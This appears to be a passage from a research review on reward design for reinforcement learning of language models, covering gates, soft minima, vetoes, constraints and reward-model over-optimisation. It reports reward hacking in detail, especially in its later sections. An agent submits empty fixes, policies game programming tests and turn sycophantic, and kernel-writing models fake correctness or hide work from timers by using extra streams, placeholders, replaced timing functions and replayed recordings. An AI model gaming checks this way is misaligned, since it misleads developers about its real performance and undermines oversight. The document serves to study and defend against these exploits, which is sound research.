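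The plain sum added all the rewards together, while the gated version counted the step rewards only if the outcome reward reached a threshold. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Submitted | Changed the code | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
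| Gate, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The plain sum gave the agent a reason not to submit, and the agent almost stopped submitting. Submitting ended the task, so the agent could earn no more step rewards, and ten correctly formatted steps added as much reward as submitting an empty change instead of nothing.

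The gate prevented this, but the agent did not fix more bugs. After 75 steps, it submitted on 94 percent of tasks but changed the code on only 22 percent, so on about 71 percent its submission was empty. The outcome reward itself encouraged this, because an empty submission earned one point more than no submission.

It is also unclear what opened the gate. Sun and colleagues write that the agent lost the step rewards only if it submitted an empty change or nothing at all. But in their equation, an outcome reward of exactly 0 also closed the gate, so only working fixes opened it. The agent almost never produced a working fix, so this version of the gate would have removed nearly all the step rewards. The improvement would then show only that dropping the step rewards was better than adding them.

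### A soft minimum over many criteria

A gate needs one term that matters most. When many criteria matter, a soft minimum can direct training towards the ones an output does worst on. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) applies this idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language-model judge marks one at a time. It normalises each criterion's scores within the group, as Liu and colleagues' GDPO does, but then takes their soft minimum instead of their average. The constant k is 1/T in the soft-minimum formula given earlier, so a larger k puts more weight on the lowest score. For small k, the soft minimum is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance of the scores across criteria. Suppose one answer has normalised scores of 1, 1 and −1, and another has 0.33 on all three criteria. GDPO gives both an advantage of 0.33. With k at 2, the soft minimum is still 0.33 for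 the even answer but −0.47 for the uneven one.

Montero and colleagues also tested subtracting the variance directly. When they subtracted the full variance, raising any criterion already more than 0.5 above the answer's average would lower the answer's advantage. With the soft minimum, improving any criterion always raises the advantage, if only slightly.

They trained Qwen models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each and raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a separate set of 5,000 health questions with its own rubrics. Each table entry gives two scores averaged over five training runs, the first from each run's best checkpoint and the second from the end of training.

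| Combining rule | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.179, then 0.064 | 0.213, then 0.035 | 0.232, then 0.039 |
| Normalise, then average (GDPO) | 0.178, then 0.111 | 0.192, then 0.022 | 0.207, then 0.042 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180, then 0.136 | 0.190, then 0.041 | 0.243, then 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180, then 0.154 | 0.214, then 0.152 | 0.254, then 0.217 |
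| One overall score from the judge | 0.167, then 0.072 | 0.196, then 0.160 | 0.242, then 0.143 |

Every method got worse after its best checkpoint, but the soft minimum lost less than GDPO at all three model sizes. For the largest model, the soft minimum's final lead over GDPO (0.175) was large compared with the variation between runs, but its lead over the hard minimum (0.060) was not. For the 7-billion-parameter model, asking the judge for one overall score instead of separate terms worked about as well as the soft minimum.

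Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k using the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the same test, which affects the comparison. The chosen schedule ended at 0.204 in that search but averaged 0.152 over the five later runs. Another schedule, which started at 1 rather than 0.5, ended at 0.000.

Second, the normalisation removed the rubrics' weights, which were 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Multiplying a 0-or-1 score by 0.3 also multiplies its spread by 0.3, so dividing by the spread cancels the weight. GDPO and the soft minimum therefore both counted optional criteria as much as essential ones. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after normalising, GDPO's final score in a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204. The weighted sum kept its weights and still declined sharply,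 so it would take repeated runs to tell whether GDPO's low score came mainly from losing the weights or from lacking a soft minimum.

The soft minimum made less difference on a simpler task, calling software tools, where the only rewards were for correct calls and correct format. The smaller model learned the format faster but reached the same final accuracy as with GDPO, 71.9 percent. The larger model reached 80.4 percent, compared with 80.7 percent with GDPO.

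Focusing on the lowest score can also magnify a judge's mistakes. Montero and colleagues randomly corrupted the marks for one criterion that the model usually did badly on. At the highest noise level, the hard minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of influence, while the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. Neither change had a detectable effect on HealthBench. But they note that they did not test errors that depend on some feature of the answer, which are the kind a policy could learn to exploit.

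### Rubrics that leave something out

A soft minimum also cannot protect a quality that no criterion measures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes hacking the judge from hacking the rubric. A model hacks the judge when the training judge accepts an answer that stronger judges would fail on the same criterion. It hacks the rubric when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important.

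*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports results from one test of the second case. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for accuracy and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

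The cause was what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria for including something in the answer, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy such criteria. Other criteria rewarded advice to see a doctor, which the model could give in a standard disclaimer. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result for incomplete proxies.

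A more accurate judge doesn't fix this problem, so researchers have tried changing the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that performance outside the training domain rises and then declines. Its method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy has less opportunity to tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, and it repairs the rubric before training. Random omission, for example, cannot add a criterion for conciseness to a rubric that lacks one.

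### Vetoes for known exploits

A veto can cancel the reward for outputs that use a known exploit. *CARE* (2026) adds "resist" criteria to a rubric, each scored 1 if the output avoids a known exploit and 0 if not. It multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by all of these scores, so one failure reduces the whole reward to zero. The paper cites Huang and colleagues (2025) among earlier work in which similar vetoes proved effective.

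Multiplication causes trouble when rewards can be negative. A bad output with a score of −0.8 would rise to 0 if the veto caught it, so the policy would gain by adding the exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided veto, which removes only positive scores:

new z = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the score from a model of people's preferences, and v is 1 if any check detects an exploit and 0 otherwise. If an image is flagged, a score of 1.2 drops to 0, while a score of −0.8 stays at −0.8. Images that pass the checks deliberately get no bonus, because a bonus would give the policy a new target to exploit.

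The one-sided veto removes the gain from an exploit without necessarily penalizing it. If the scores in a group are centred on zero, an exploitative image whose score is reduced to 0 still ranks above every non-exploitative image that scored below average. In *CARE*, a vetoed output gets zero, which is the lowest possible reward if the rubric gives no negative marks. This deters exploits more strongly, but a good output vetoed by mistake loses its whole reward.

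### A gate set by a trained detector

Hand-written vetoes catch only the exploits that someone has thought of. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called the Hacker to find exploits that get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. It trains a second model, the Auditor, to detect these exploits by using the reward model's internal activations for an answer to estimate the probability, a, that the answer is genuine.

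To train the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues need examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good. They therefore select answers that score higher than the one people preferred, and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. After this contest, they fix the Auditor and use it as a soft gate while training a new policy:

R = reward model's score × a^γ

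The exponent γ sets how strict the gate is. Because this is a multiplication, it too assumes that scores are not negative.

Beigi and colleagues tested the gate on three problems: abandoning correct answers when a user disagrees (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its third column of results is for a reward model they retrained on the Hacker's outputs, with no gate.

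| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Success on held-out programming tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

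The gate almost eliminated the rise in sycophancy and reduced helpfulness very little. On programming tasks, it reduced gaming by two thirds and slightly raised success on held-out tests, which the policy could not game. Even with the gate, the policy gamed the programming tasks nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Because the experiment used held-out tests and measured sycophancy separately, it provides better evidence about faking than most experiments with composite rewards.

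The gate worked because it cut the reward for exploits far more than for genuine answers. Among high-scoring answers, exploits kept 5 to 7 percent of their reward, while genuine answers kept 78 to 82 percent. The Auditor misclassified 4 to 9 percent of each kind. It seems to have done better here than in the main detection test, so this sample was probably easier.

Beigi and colleagues found that hacking continued to fall as they made the gate stricter, but beyond a γ of 2 or 3 the gate also began to suppress good behaviour. The Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89. An answer at that level keeps 79 percent of its reward with γ at 2, but would keep only half with γ at 6.

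The Auditor also detects some exploits poorly if it hasn't trained on them. After training on either sycophancy or answer length, it detected the other nearly as well as the one it trained on, but it did little better than chance at detecting gaming of programming tests.

Beigi and colleagues argue that the gate beats the retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually evade. However, their Auditor is also fixed while the policy trains. They expect it to hold up because it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it. That expectation is reasonable for exploits like the Hacker's, but a more capable policy, or one that trains for longer, may find others.

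## Training experiments with floors on learned reward scores

Beigi and colleagues put a gate on a reward model because policies learn to get high scores from it with bad answers. A developer can also stop raising a learned score once it no longer tracks quality, or require it to stay above a minimum. Both methods usually use constraints with multipliers, which researchers have tested on conversation, driving and mathematics.

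### When a rising score stops meaning better answers

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and long training against it tends to produce answers unlike any in that set. The reward model's score keeps rising, but the answers get better for a while and then get worse. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation.

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, trained policies against the proxy, and tracked the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that they found larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

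The usual penalty on drift is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities are from the original model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that this penalty alone has proved inadequate against reward hacking. The penalty is the same for a move towards better answers as for an equal move towards an exploit.

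### Finding where each score misleads

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied over-optimisation of a composite reward by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. The first reward term, METEOR, measures how closely a reply's wording matches the human speaker's actual reply. The second, intent, is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question", and 0 otherwise.

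They measured quality as the average of six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the human reply and three for diversity. They chose these metrics to reveal over-optimisation, not to model human preferences.

When the researchers trained policies on one reward term alone, quality first improved and then declined as that term's score rose. They call the score at which quality peaked the proxy point. To find the best pair of scores, they fitted a surface to the quality of all these runs and took its highest point, a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. This pair differed from the proxy points they had found for each term separately.

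The peaks can differ because two reward terms may reward the same habit. Suppose quality is a + b − ½a² − ½b² − ½ab, where a and b are the two scores and the last term is the harm from overdoing a habit that raises both. If b stays at 0, quality peaks at 0.5 when a is 1, and the same holds with the scores reversed. Raising both scores to 1 also gives a quality of 0.5, so raising the second score to 1 as well adds nothing. Quality is highest, at 0.67, when both scores are 0.67.

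### Holding the scores at their targets

The most successful version of the method by Moskovitz and colleagues no longer maximises the two scores. Instead, it solves this problem:

minimise the KL divergence from the original model, subject to average METEOR = 0.23 and average intent = 0.48

Each score i has a target θᵢ and a multiplier ξᵢ. The update is roughly the earlier rule for λ, except that ξᵢ can also become negative:

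new ξᵢ = ξᵢ + η(θᵢ − average rᵢ)

The program then passes each multiplier through the tanh function, which keeps its weight between −1 and 1, and combines the advantages:

A = (2 − tanh ξ₁ − tanh ξ₂) × A₀ + tanh ξ₁ × A₁ + tanh ξ₂ × A₂

Here A₀ is the advantage for staying close to the original model, and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two scores. For example, METEOR might be below its target with a weight of 0.5, and intent above its target with a weight of −0.3. Staying close to the original model would then get a weight of 1.8. Because intent's weight is negative, the policy would lose reward by raising intent further, so each target acts as both a floor and a cap.

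Moskovitz and colleagues compared five versions, each over five runs.

| Version | What the policy aims for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | A high weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Worse than floors or exact targets |
| Floors | Staying close, with each score at or above its target | Second best, but intent rose past its target |
| Exact targets | Staying close, with each score at its target | Best at the end of training |
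| Caps | A high weighted sum, with each score at or below its target | Caps held, but training was less stable |
| Distance penalty | A small squared distance from each target | Worse than floors or exact targets |

Quality rose faster at first but levelled off sooner when the targets were 10 percent lower, and it fell when they were 10 percent higher because the policy went past the useful range. Targets taken from each reward's separate peak did worse than the pair chosen jointly. When training lasted three times as long, the policy with exact targets was more stable than the one with fixed weights.

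The fixed weights and the search for the targets each had ten tuning runs, so the comparison was fair in that respect. However, the same quality measure was used to set the targets and to judge the results, so it was not held out. The experiment supports using a good but resource-intensive measure to decide how far to raise scores on measures that take fewer resources, but it doesn't show that the targets protect any quality that the resource-intensive measure misses.

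Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that searches for the targets within a single run, checking quality at intervals. It performed well and saved a lot of computation, though some runs got stuck at a local optimum. They caution that few pairs of targets were achievable, so the search may have started near a good one.

### Stable scores with changing quality

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method of Moskovitz and colleagues with learned reward models and a larger policy, Alpaca-7B. The proxy reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model served as the gold judge. The method kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change, and training was unstable. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone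 may not be enough to show when over-optimisation begins.

Many different policies can earn the same average score, including one that mixes poor answers with a few that the reward model badly overrates.

Dai and colleagues compared the proxy's accuracy on answers that resembled the proxy's training data and answers that didn't. They called a token unsupported if a model of that data gave it no chance of appearing at that point. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons when the answers contained only supported tokens, but on only 58.1 percent when they contained unsupported ones, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

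The paper's own method assigns the lowest possible value to every unsupported token and leaves the others unchanged. In effect, it penalizes answers that the reward model can't score reliably, rather than answers with low scores. It achieved the highest gold score with all three proxies.

Dai and colleagues used a single reward model instead of the two reward terms Moskovitz and colleagues had used, and they tested the earlier method as a rival to their own, so this was not an exact replication. Instability may also explain part of the change in the gold score. Only one policy with a given average score is closest to the original model, so a run that had fully settled there would have stopped changing.

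### Limits on average harm

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, places a limit on a learned harm score, which amounts to a floor on harmlessness. Human raters say which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. Developers train a reward model r on the first set of judgements and a cost model c on the second. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the objective:

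maximise average r − β × KL divergence, subject to average c ≤ τ

The policy's reward is r − λc, where c is the harm score and λ is the multiplier. The limit, τ, applies to the average harm score, so harmless answers can offset very harmful ones. If 95 answers have a harm score of −1 and five have a score of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of 0.

Chittepu and colleagues describe several later variants. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, so low scores cannot simply cancel high ones. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

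Their own method leaves the language model unchanged. Its most successful version samples several answers to each prompt and selects the one with the highest r − λc. Average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the λ that meets the limit. They report that this version performs nearly as well as methods that retrain the model.

None of these methods protects against harmful answers that the cost model underrates.

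### Constraints that do not settle

The policy and the multiplier also react to each other, which can prevent training from settling. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple system. If x stands for the policy and y for the multiplier, one version of their example is

new x = x + 0.1y

new y = y − 0.1x

The solution is zero for both, but from any other starting point the pair spirals outward, getting 0.5 percent farther from the solution with each step, or 64 percent over 100 steps. Li and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees apply only to the average over a whole run, but developers release the final model. Their method damps the spiral by basing each update on a prediction of the next one.

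*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with several floors in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy. Standard multiplier methods always train on a weighted sum, so they can fail on such problems even if the multipliers settle. The paper's method gives the agent the current multipliers as input and keeps updating them while it acts, so the agent can switch between behaviours to meet all the floors on average.

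A floor that the policy cannot reach is even worse. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulated agent with the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. With no bound on the multiplier, the policy updates grew larger and larger until performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers so that their total stays fixed prevents this growth.

### Multipliers under GRPO

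A multiplier can enforce a floor only if raising the multiplier gives the floor more influence on the policy. Girgis and colleagues found that GRPO interferes with this effect when the program adds the terms before normalising the total.

Suppose a robot makes eight attempts to cross a grid. All eight reach the goal, but one steps on lava, so seven attempts get a reward of 1 and the other gets 1 − λ. Dividing by the spread of these rewards cancels λ, so the safe attempts get an advantage of +0.38 and the unsafe one gets −2.65, whether λ is 0.02 or 2. If the attempts also differ in whether they reach the goal, changing λ changes the total spread and therefore the influence of every term.

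The remedy is to normalise each term separately, as Ichihara and colleagues did, and then apply the multipliers. With λ at 0.02, the lava term then adds only 0.008 to each safe attempt's advantage and subtracts only 0.053 from the unsafe one's.

Girgis and colleagues tested this in a grid where lava covered a fifth of the squares and the robot had to recharge its battery. They limited the rates of stepping on lava and running low on power to 1 percent each. When the program added the terms first, both rates fell to almost zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. With the remedy, the rates moved towards the 1 percent limit, and the five runs differed less from one another.

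They also trained Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, rewarding short answers subject to floors on correctness, format and giving a whole number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with Liu and colleagues' GDPO for comparison.

| Model size | GDPO | Floors, add first | Floors, normalise first | Floors with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 60.4 |
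| 3 billion | 77.0 | 75.1 | 80.2 | 64.2 |
| 7 billion | 76.8 | 73.1 | 88.7 | 89.1 |

Normalising first gave more correct answers than adding first at every model size. It also led the largest model to write longer answers, averaging 257 tokens, compared with 120 with adding first and 127 with GDPO. The floors therefore stopped the policy from giving up correctness for brevity. A heavier fixed weight on correctness might have had a similar effect, both here and in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

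### Floors on the average and on each output

Girgis and colleagues also compared floors on the average score with a gate on each output. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a simulated car. The test score is a product of several factors, so it falls to zero if the car collides, leaves the road area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise, it depends on progress, comfort and similar qualities.

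One policy was trained directly on this gated score. Others were rewarded for the remaining qualities but had to satisfy the first three rules at least 99 percent of the time on average. The fixed weights in the table are the best of the four combinations tested.

| Training | Test score, real scenes | Test score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in road area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
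| Gate on each output | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| Fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Average floors, add first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Average floors, normalise first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| Average floors with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

The gated policy scored lower than the original model on the measure it trained on. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal whenever an output breaks any rule. A second reason may be that when every attempt at a scene passes the gate, the attempts differ only in qualities such as progress, so the policy learns to drive faster. Its progress score on real scenes rose from 0.836 to 0.944, while its rate of avoiding collisions fell from 95.3 to 89.7 percent. The test used harder scenes, where faster driving may have been riskier.

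The average floors worked better, but none of these policies reached 99 percent for staying in the road area. A multiplier increases the pressure on a policy to meet a floor but doesn't guarantee that it will.

These floors also prevent harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, because each rule scores an output only as pass or fail and the average is the share of outputs that pass. In the earlier harm example, 5 percent of the answers would fail, which exceeds a 1 percent limit on failures even though the average harm score looks acceptable.

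A floor on the average of a pass-or-fail score still allows some failures, which is reasonable for answer length but much less so for dangerous instructions. A gate gives no reward to any reply that fails, though it cannot guarantee that the trained policy never fails. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* requires replies to pass all three checks. Replies that fail still influence the update as negative examples, provided that some replies in the group pass.

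### Several reward models for one goal

Developers can also combine several reward models of the same goal, as Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. Dai and colleagues describe two rules for cautious ensembles. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. Both reduce the reward for outputs that only some of the models overrate.

To see why some errors survive, write model i's score as

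rᵢ = true quality + shared error + own error of model i

Averaging more models reduces the effect of their individual errors if those errors are independent. An error shared by all the models appears in every score, so neither averaging the scores nor taking the minimum reduces it.

Combining reward models' scores cautiously can even favour an error that the models share. Suppose two answers both have a true quality of 5. Four models each give the first answer 7 because they overrate its confident style, and they give the second answer 4, 5, 5 and 6. The average favours the first answer by 7 to 5, and the minimum favours it by 7 to 4. A penalty for disagreement also widens the gap, because only the second answer's scores vary.

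Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors on answers that those comparisons don't cover. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Dai and colleagues tested ensembles of four reward models with both cautious rules and found that over-optimisation was still a problem. They suggest that all the models may overrate the same unfamiliar answers, and that the policy produces more of these answers as training continues.

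### Flattening high scores

Another approach is to reduce the benefit of raising a score that is already high. Wang and colleagues, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), and Fu and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), proposed rewards that flatten in this way. One suitable formula is

R = ln σ(r − r₀)

where r₀ is a reference score, such as that of an acceptable answer. Raising r from r₀ to r₀ + 2 adds 0.57 to the reward, the next 2 points add 0.11, and the 6 points after that add only 0.02. Well below r₀, each lost point of r costs nearly a full point of reward.

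A sum of flattened terms therefore works rather like a set of soft floors. Suppose one answer scores 4 above the reference on helpfulness and 2 below it on accuracy, while another scores 1 above on both. Both answers have a plain sum of 2. With flattening, the balanced answer gets the higher reward, −0.63 compared with −2.15.

Flattening requires r₀ to be roughly, but not exactly, at the turning point. If a score becomes misleading before it reaches r₀, the policy still has a strong incentive to keep raising it. Flattening also preserves the order of outputs on a single score, so an exploit with the highest score still ranks first.

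GRPO can undo much of the flattening of a single reward, because it divides by the group's spread, which amplifies small differences. A hard cap avoids this by making all scores above the cap equal.

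## Cases in which the quality check was itself exploited

A cap limits what a policy gains from one misleading score, but a gate fails if the policy can pass its check without meeting the standard. GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in AI systems, are a natural test case. A fast kernel is useless if its output is wrong, so developers normally reward speed only after a correctness check.

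Most of the studies use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task gives the model a working program in PyTorch, a standard AI library, to rewrite so that it runs faster. The evaluation program runs both versions on random inputs and checks that their outputs match within a small tolerance. The speedup is the original's running time divided by the new version's, so 2× means half the running time.

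Three training projects used hard gates that gave a wrong kernel a reward of 0, but they rewarded correct kernels differently. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used 0.3 plus the speedup. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) initially used 1 plus the speedup, capped at 3. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) used σ(speedup − 0.8), which flattens out at high speedups. The table applies these formulas to five outputs.

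| Output | Kevin | Dr. Kernel | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, half the reference speed | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| Correct, same speed | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Correct, 3× | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| Correct, but the timer wrongly shows 18× | 18.3 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

These gates stop a policy from trading correctness for speed. When Baronio and colleagues also rewarded kernels that merely compiled or ran, the model focused on compiling and running and neglected correctness. A length penalty had a similar effect on another model, which stopped writing out its reasoning within 10 training steps.

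The gates leave other ways to earn reward without doing the task. A wrong kernel may pass the correctness test, often because the test covers too few kinds of input. The timer may miss some of the computation. The program may also call PyTorch for the whole task. Its output is then correct and it runs at the reference speed, so it earns more than a genuine kernel that runs at half that speed.

### Hacks that spread when honest attempts fail

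Baronio and colleagues first trained smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. These models often copied the PyTorch code into their answers. Some answers contained a broken kernel and an error handler that fell back on PyTorch, and others inherited the reference program unchanged.

Baronio and colleagues attribute the spread of these hacks to how GRPO compares attempts. If a model can't write a correct kernel, the attempts that copy PyTorch are probably the only ones that earn any reward. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and one copies PyTorch, the copy gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, those figures would be the same if the copy earned 0.01 instead of 1.3, so reducing the reward for a trivial pass would not help.

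They switched to QwQ-32B, a more capable model with 32 billion parameters. Real kernels could then compete with the copies, but copying is still rewarded. If one of the other 15 attempts is a real kernel with a 1.5× speedup, that kernel gets an advantage of +3.09 and the copy gets +2.13.

The stronger model kept hacking, but less obviously. On tasks that chain several operations, it wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's built-in operators, an error handler, or a placeholder keyword that the inherited versions relied on.

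The finished model, Kevin, solved 82 percent of 100 test tasks, compared with 56 percent for QwQ-32B, and its mean speedup rose from 0.53× to 1.10×. Each figure counts the best of many attempts. Kevin clearly learned to write better kernels, but Baronio and colleagues give no hacking rate from before or after the new rules, so it is unknown whether it stopped hacking. Their explanation of why hacks spread is plausible but has not been tested directly, since the switch to a different model changed size and earlier training as well as ability. A better test would be to train one model on easy and hard tasks separately and count the hacks in each.

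### Wrong kernels that pass the correctness test

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found similar behaviour in seven frontier models tested without further training. One task asked for a faster version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so the output was correct on every test input, and the reported speedup was 374×.

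More tests of the same kind would not expose this kernel. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to speed up kernels. They compared outputs on 1,000 random inputs because they considered the five used in earlier work too few. Testing 1,000 inputs will catch an error that occurs once in a hundred, but it will not catch a fake ReLU if the inputs are all non-negative, because the fake is correct on every one of them.

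Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the inputs in their hidden tests, using the original numbers and those numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. The fake ReLU passes the first three tests and fails the last. A kernel that fails any of the four counts as incorrect.

The hidden tests affected 11.6 percent of problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that rely on the usual inputs, but some failures may be honest mistakes, since the tests with larger and smaller numbers also check for overflow and rounding errors. On single-operation tasks, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×. The effect would have looked far larger with an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean that Zhang and colleagues use. If 99 of 100 kernels ran at the reference speed and one falsely showed 374×, the ordinary average would be 4.7× and the geometric mean would be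 1.06×.

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on kernels that the models had already written. The tests therefore reveal past exploits but don't show whether a model would stop exploiting if its reward depended on passing them. If a developer added the same four tests to the reward, the policy could learn shortcuts that pass all four, and the developer would need new tests to detect those shortcuts.

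Baronio and colleagues found that a kernel passed the evaluation after computing only part of the answer, because the rest was already in memory. The evaluation program ran the PyTorch version just before the new kernel, which could then reuse the memory that still held the correct output. Better inputs alone would not have fixed this flaw, so they changed the order to run the new kernel first.

Sometimes the flaw is in the task itself. Zhang and colleagues removed three KernelBench tasks in which the correct output is always zero. A kernel that skips the calculation and returns zeros meets the specification, so it would pass any correctness test. Tehrani and colleagues also removed tasks that a model could solve by filling in a constant.

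### Work that the timer missed

A graphics processor can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. During CUDA-L1's early training, the model learned to move work onto extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work finished. Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of 250 kernels (32.8 percent), and it produced a false overall speedup of 18×.

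They report that changing the prompt was not enough, so they made the timer wait for every stream. The final system's average speedup was 3.12×, and its median was 1.42×. The lower average suggests that the correction removed most of the false speedup. It is weaker evidence about hacking in general, because an average does not show how many kernels use other tricks.

CUDA-L1 also wrote kernels that returned a placeholder instead of a result. The placeholder did its calculation only when the correctness test examined it, after the timer had stopped. After outside users on GitHub spotted this, Li and colleagues required each output to be an ordinary, fully stored result before the timer stops. The model also shrank the task by reducing settings such as the batch size. In other cases it stored earlier results and returned them when a new input had the same memory address. These stored results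 should fail the correctness test, but a few were close enough to the right answer to fall within its tolerance.

Li and colleagues added three general defences against exploits that nobody had yet identified:

- A second language model inspects a kernel whenever the reward jumps sharply, and sees the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks. A hack with a modest gain would not trigger an inspection.
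- The training program limits each normalised reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. This weakens the pull of a huge false speedup but still rewards it at least as much as any honest kernel. The paper justifies the limit on the grounds that a 1.5× speedup is already significant, which confuses standard deviations with speedups.
- Any kernel with a speedup above 3×, or more than twice the previous best, runs again on another graphics processor of the same type. This catches random timing errors, but a kernel that hides its work from the timer will do so on both machines.

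Exploits of the timer are common outside training too. In *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark with 235 tasks, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try repeatedly to improve kernels. Their checks flagged 14.5 percent of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. A language model made some of these judgements by reading the code, so the checks may have flagged some legitimate submissions and missed some hacks.

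Some agents moved work to background threads, and others replaced the timing functions with their own versions. Some did the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster, and converted the result back. In one case, the agent recorded a sequence of operations for the processor to replay. The recording pass did the calculation and stored the correct output, so the agent passed the correctness test. The timer measured the replays, which did none of the calculation.

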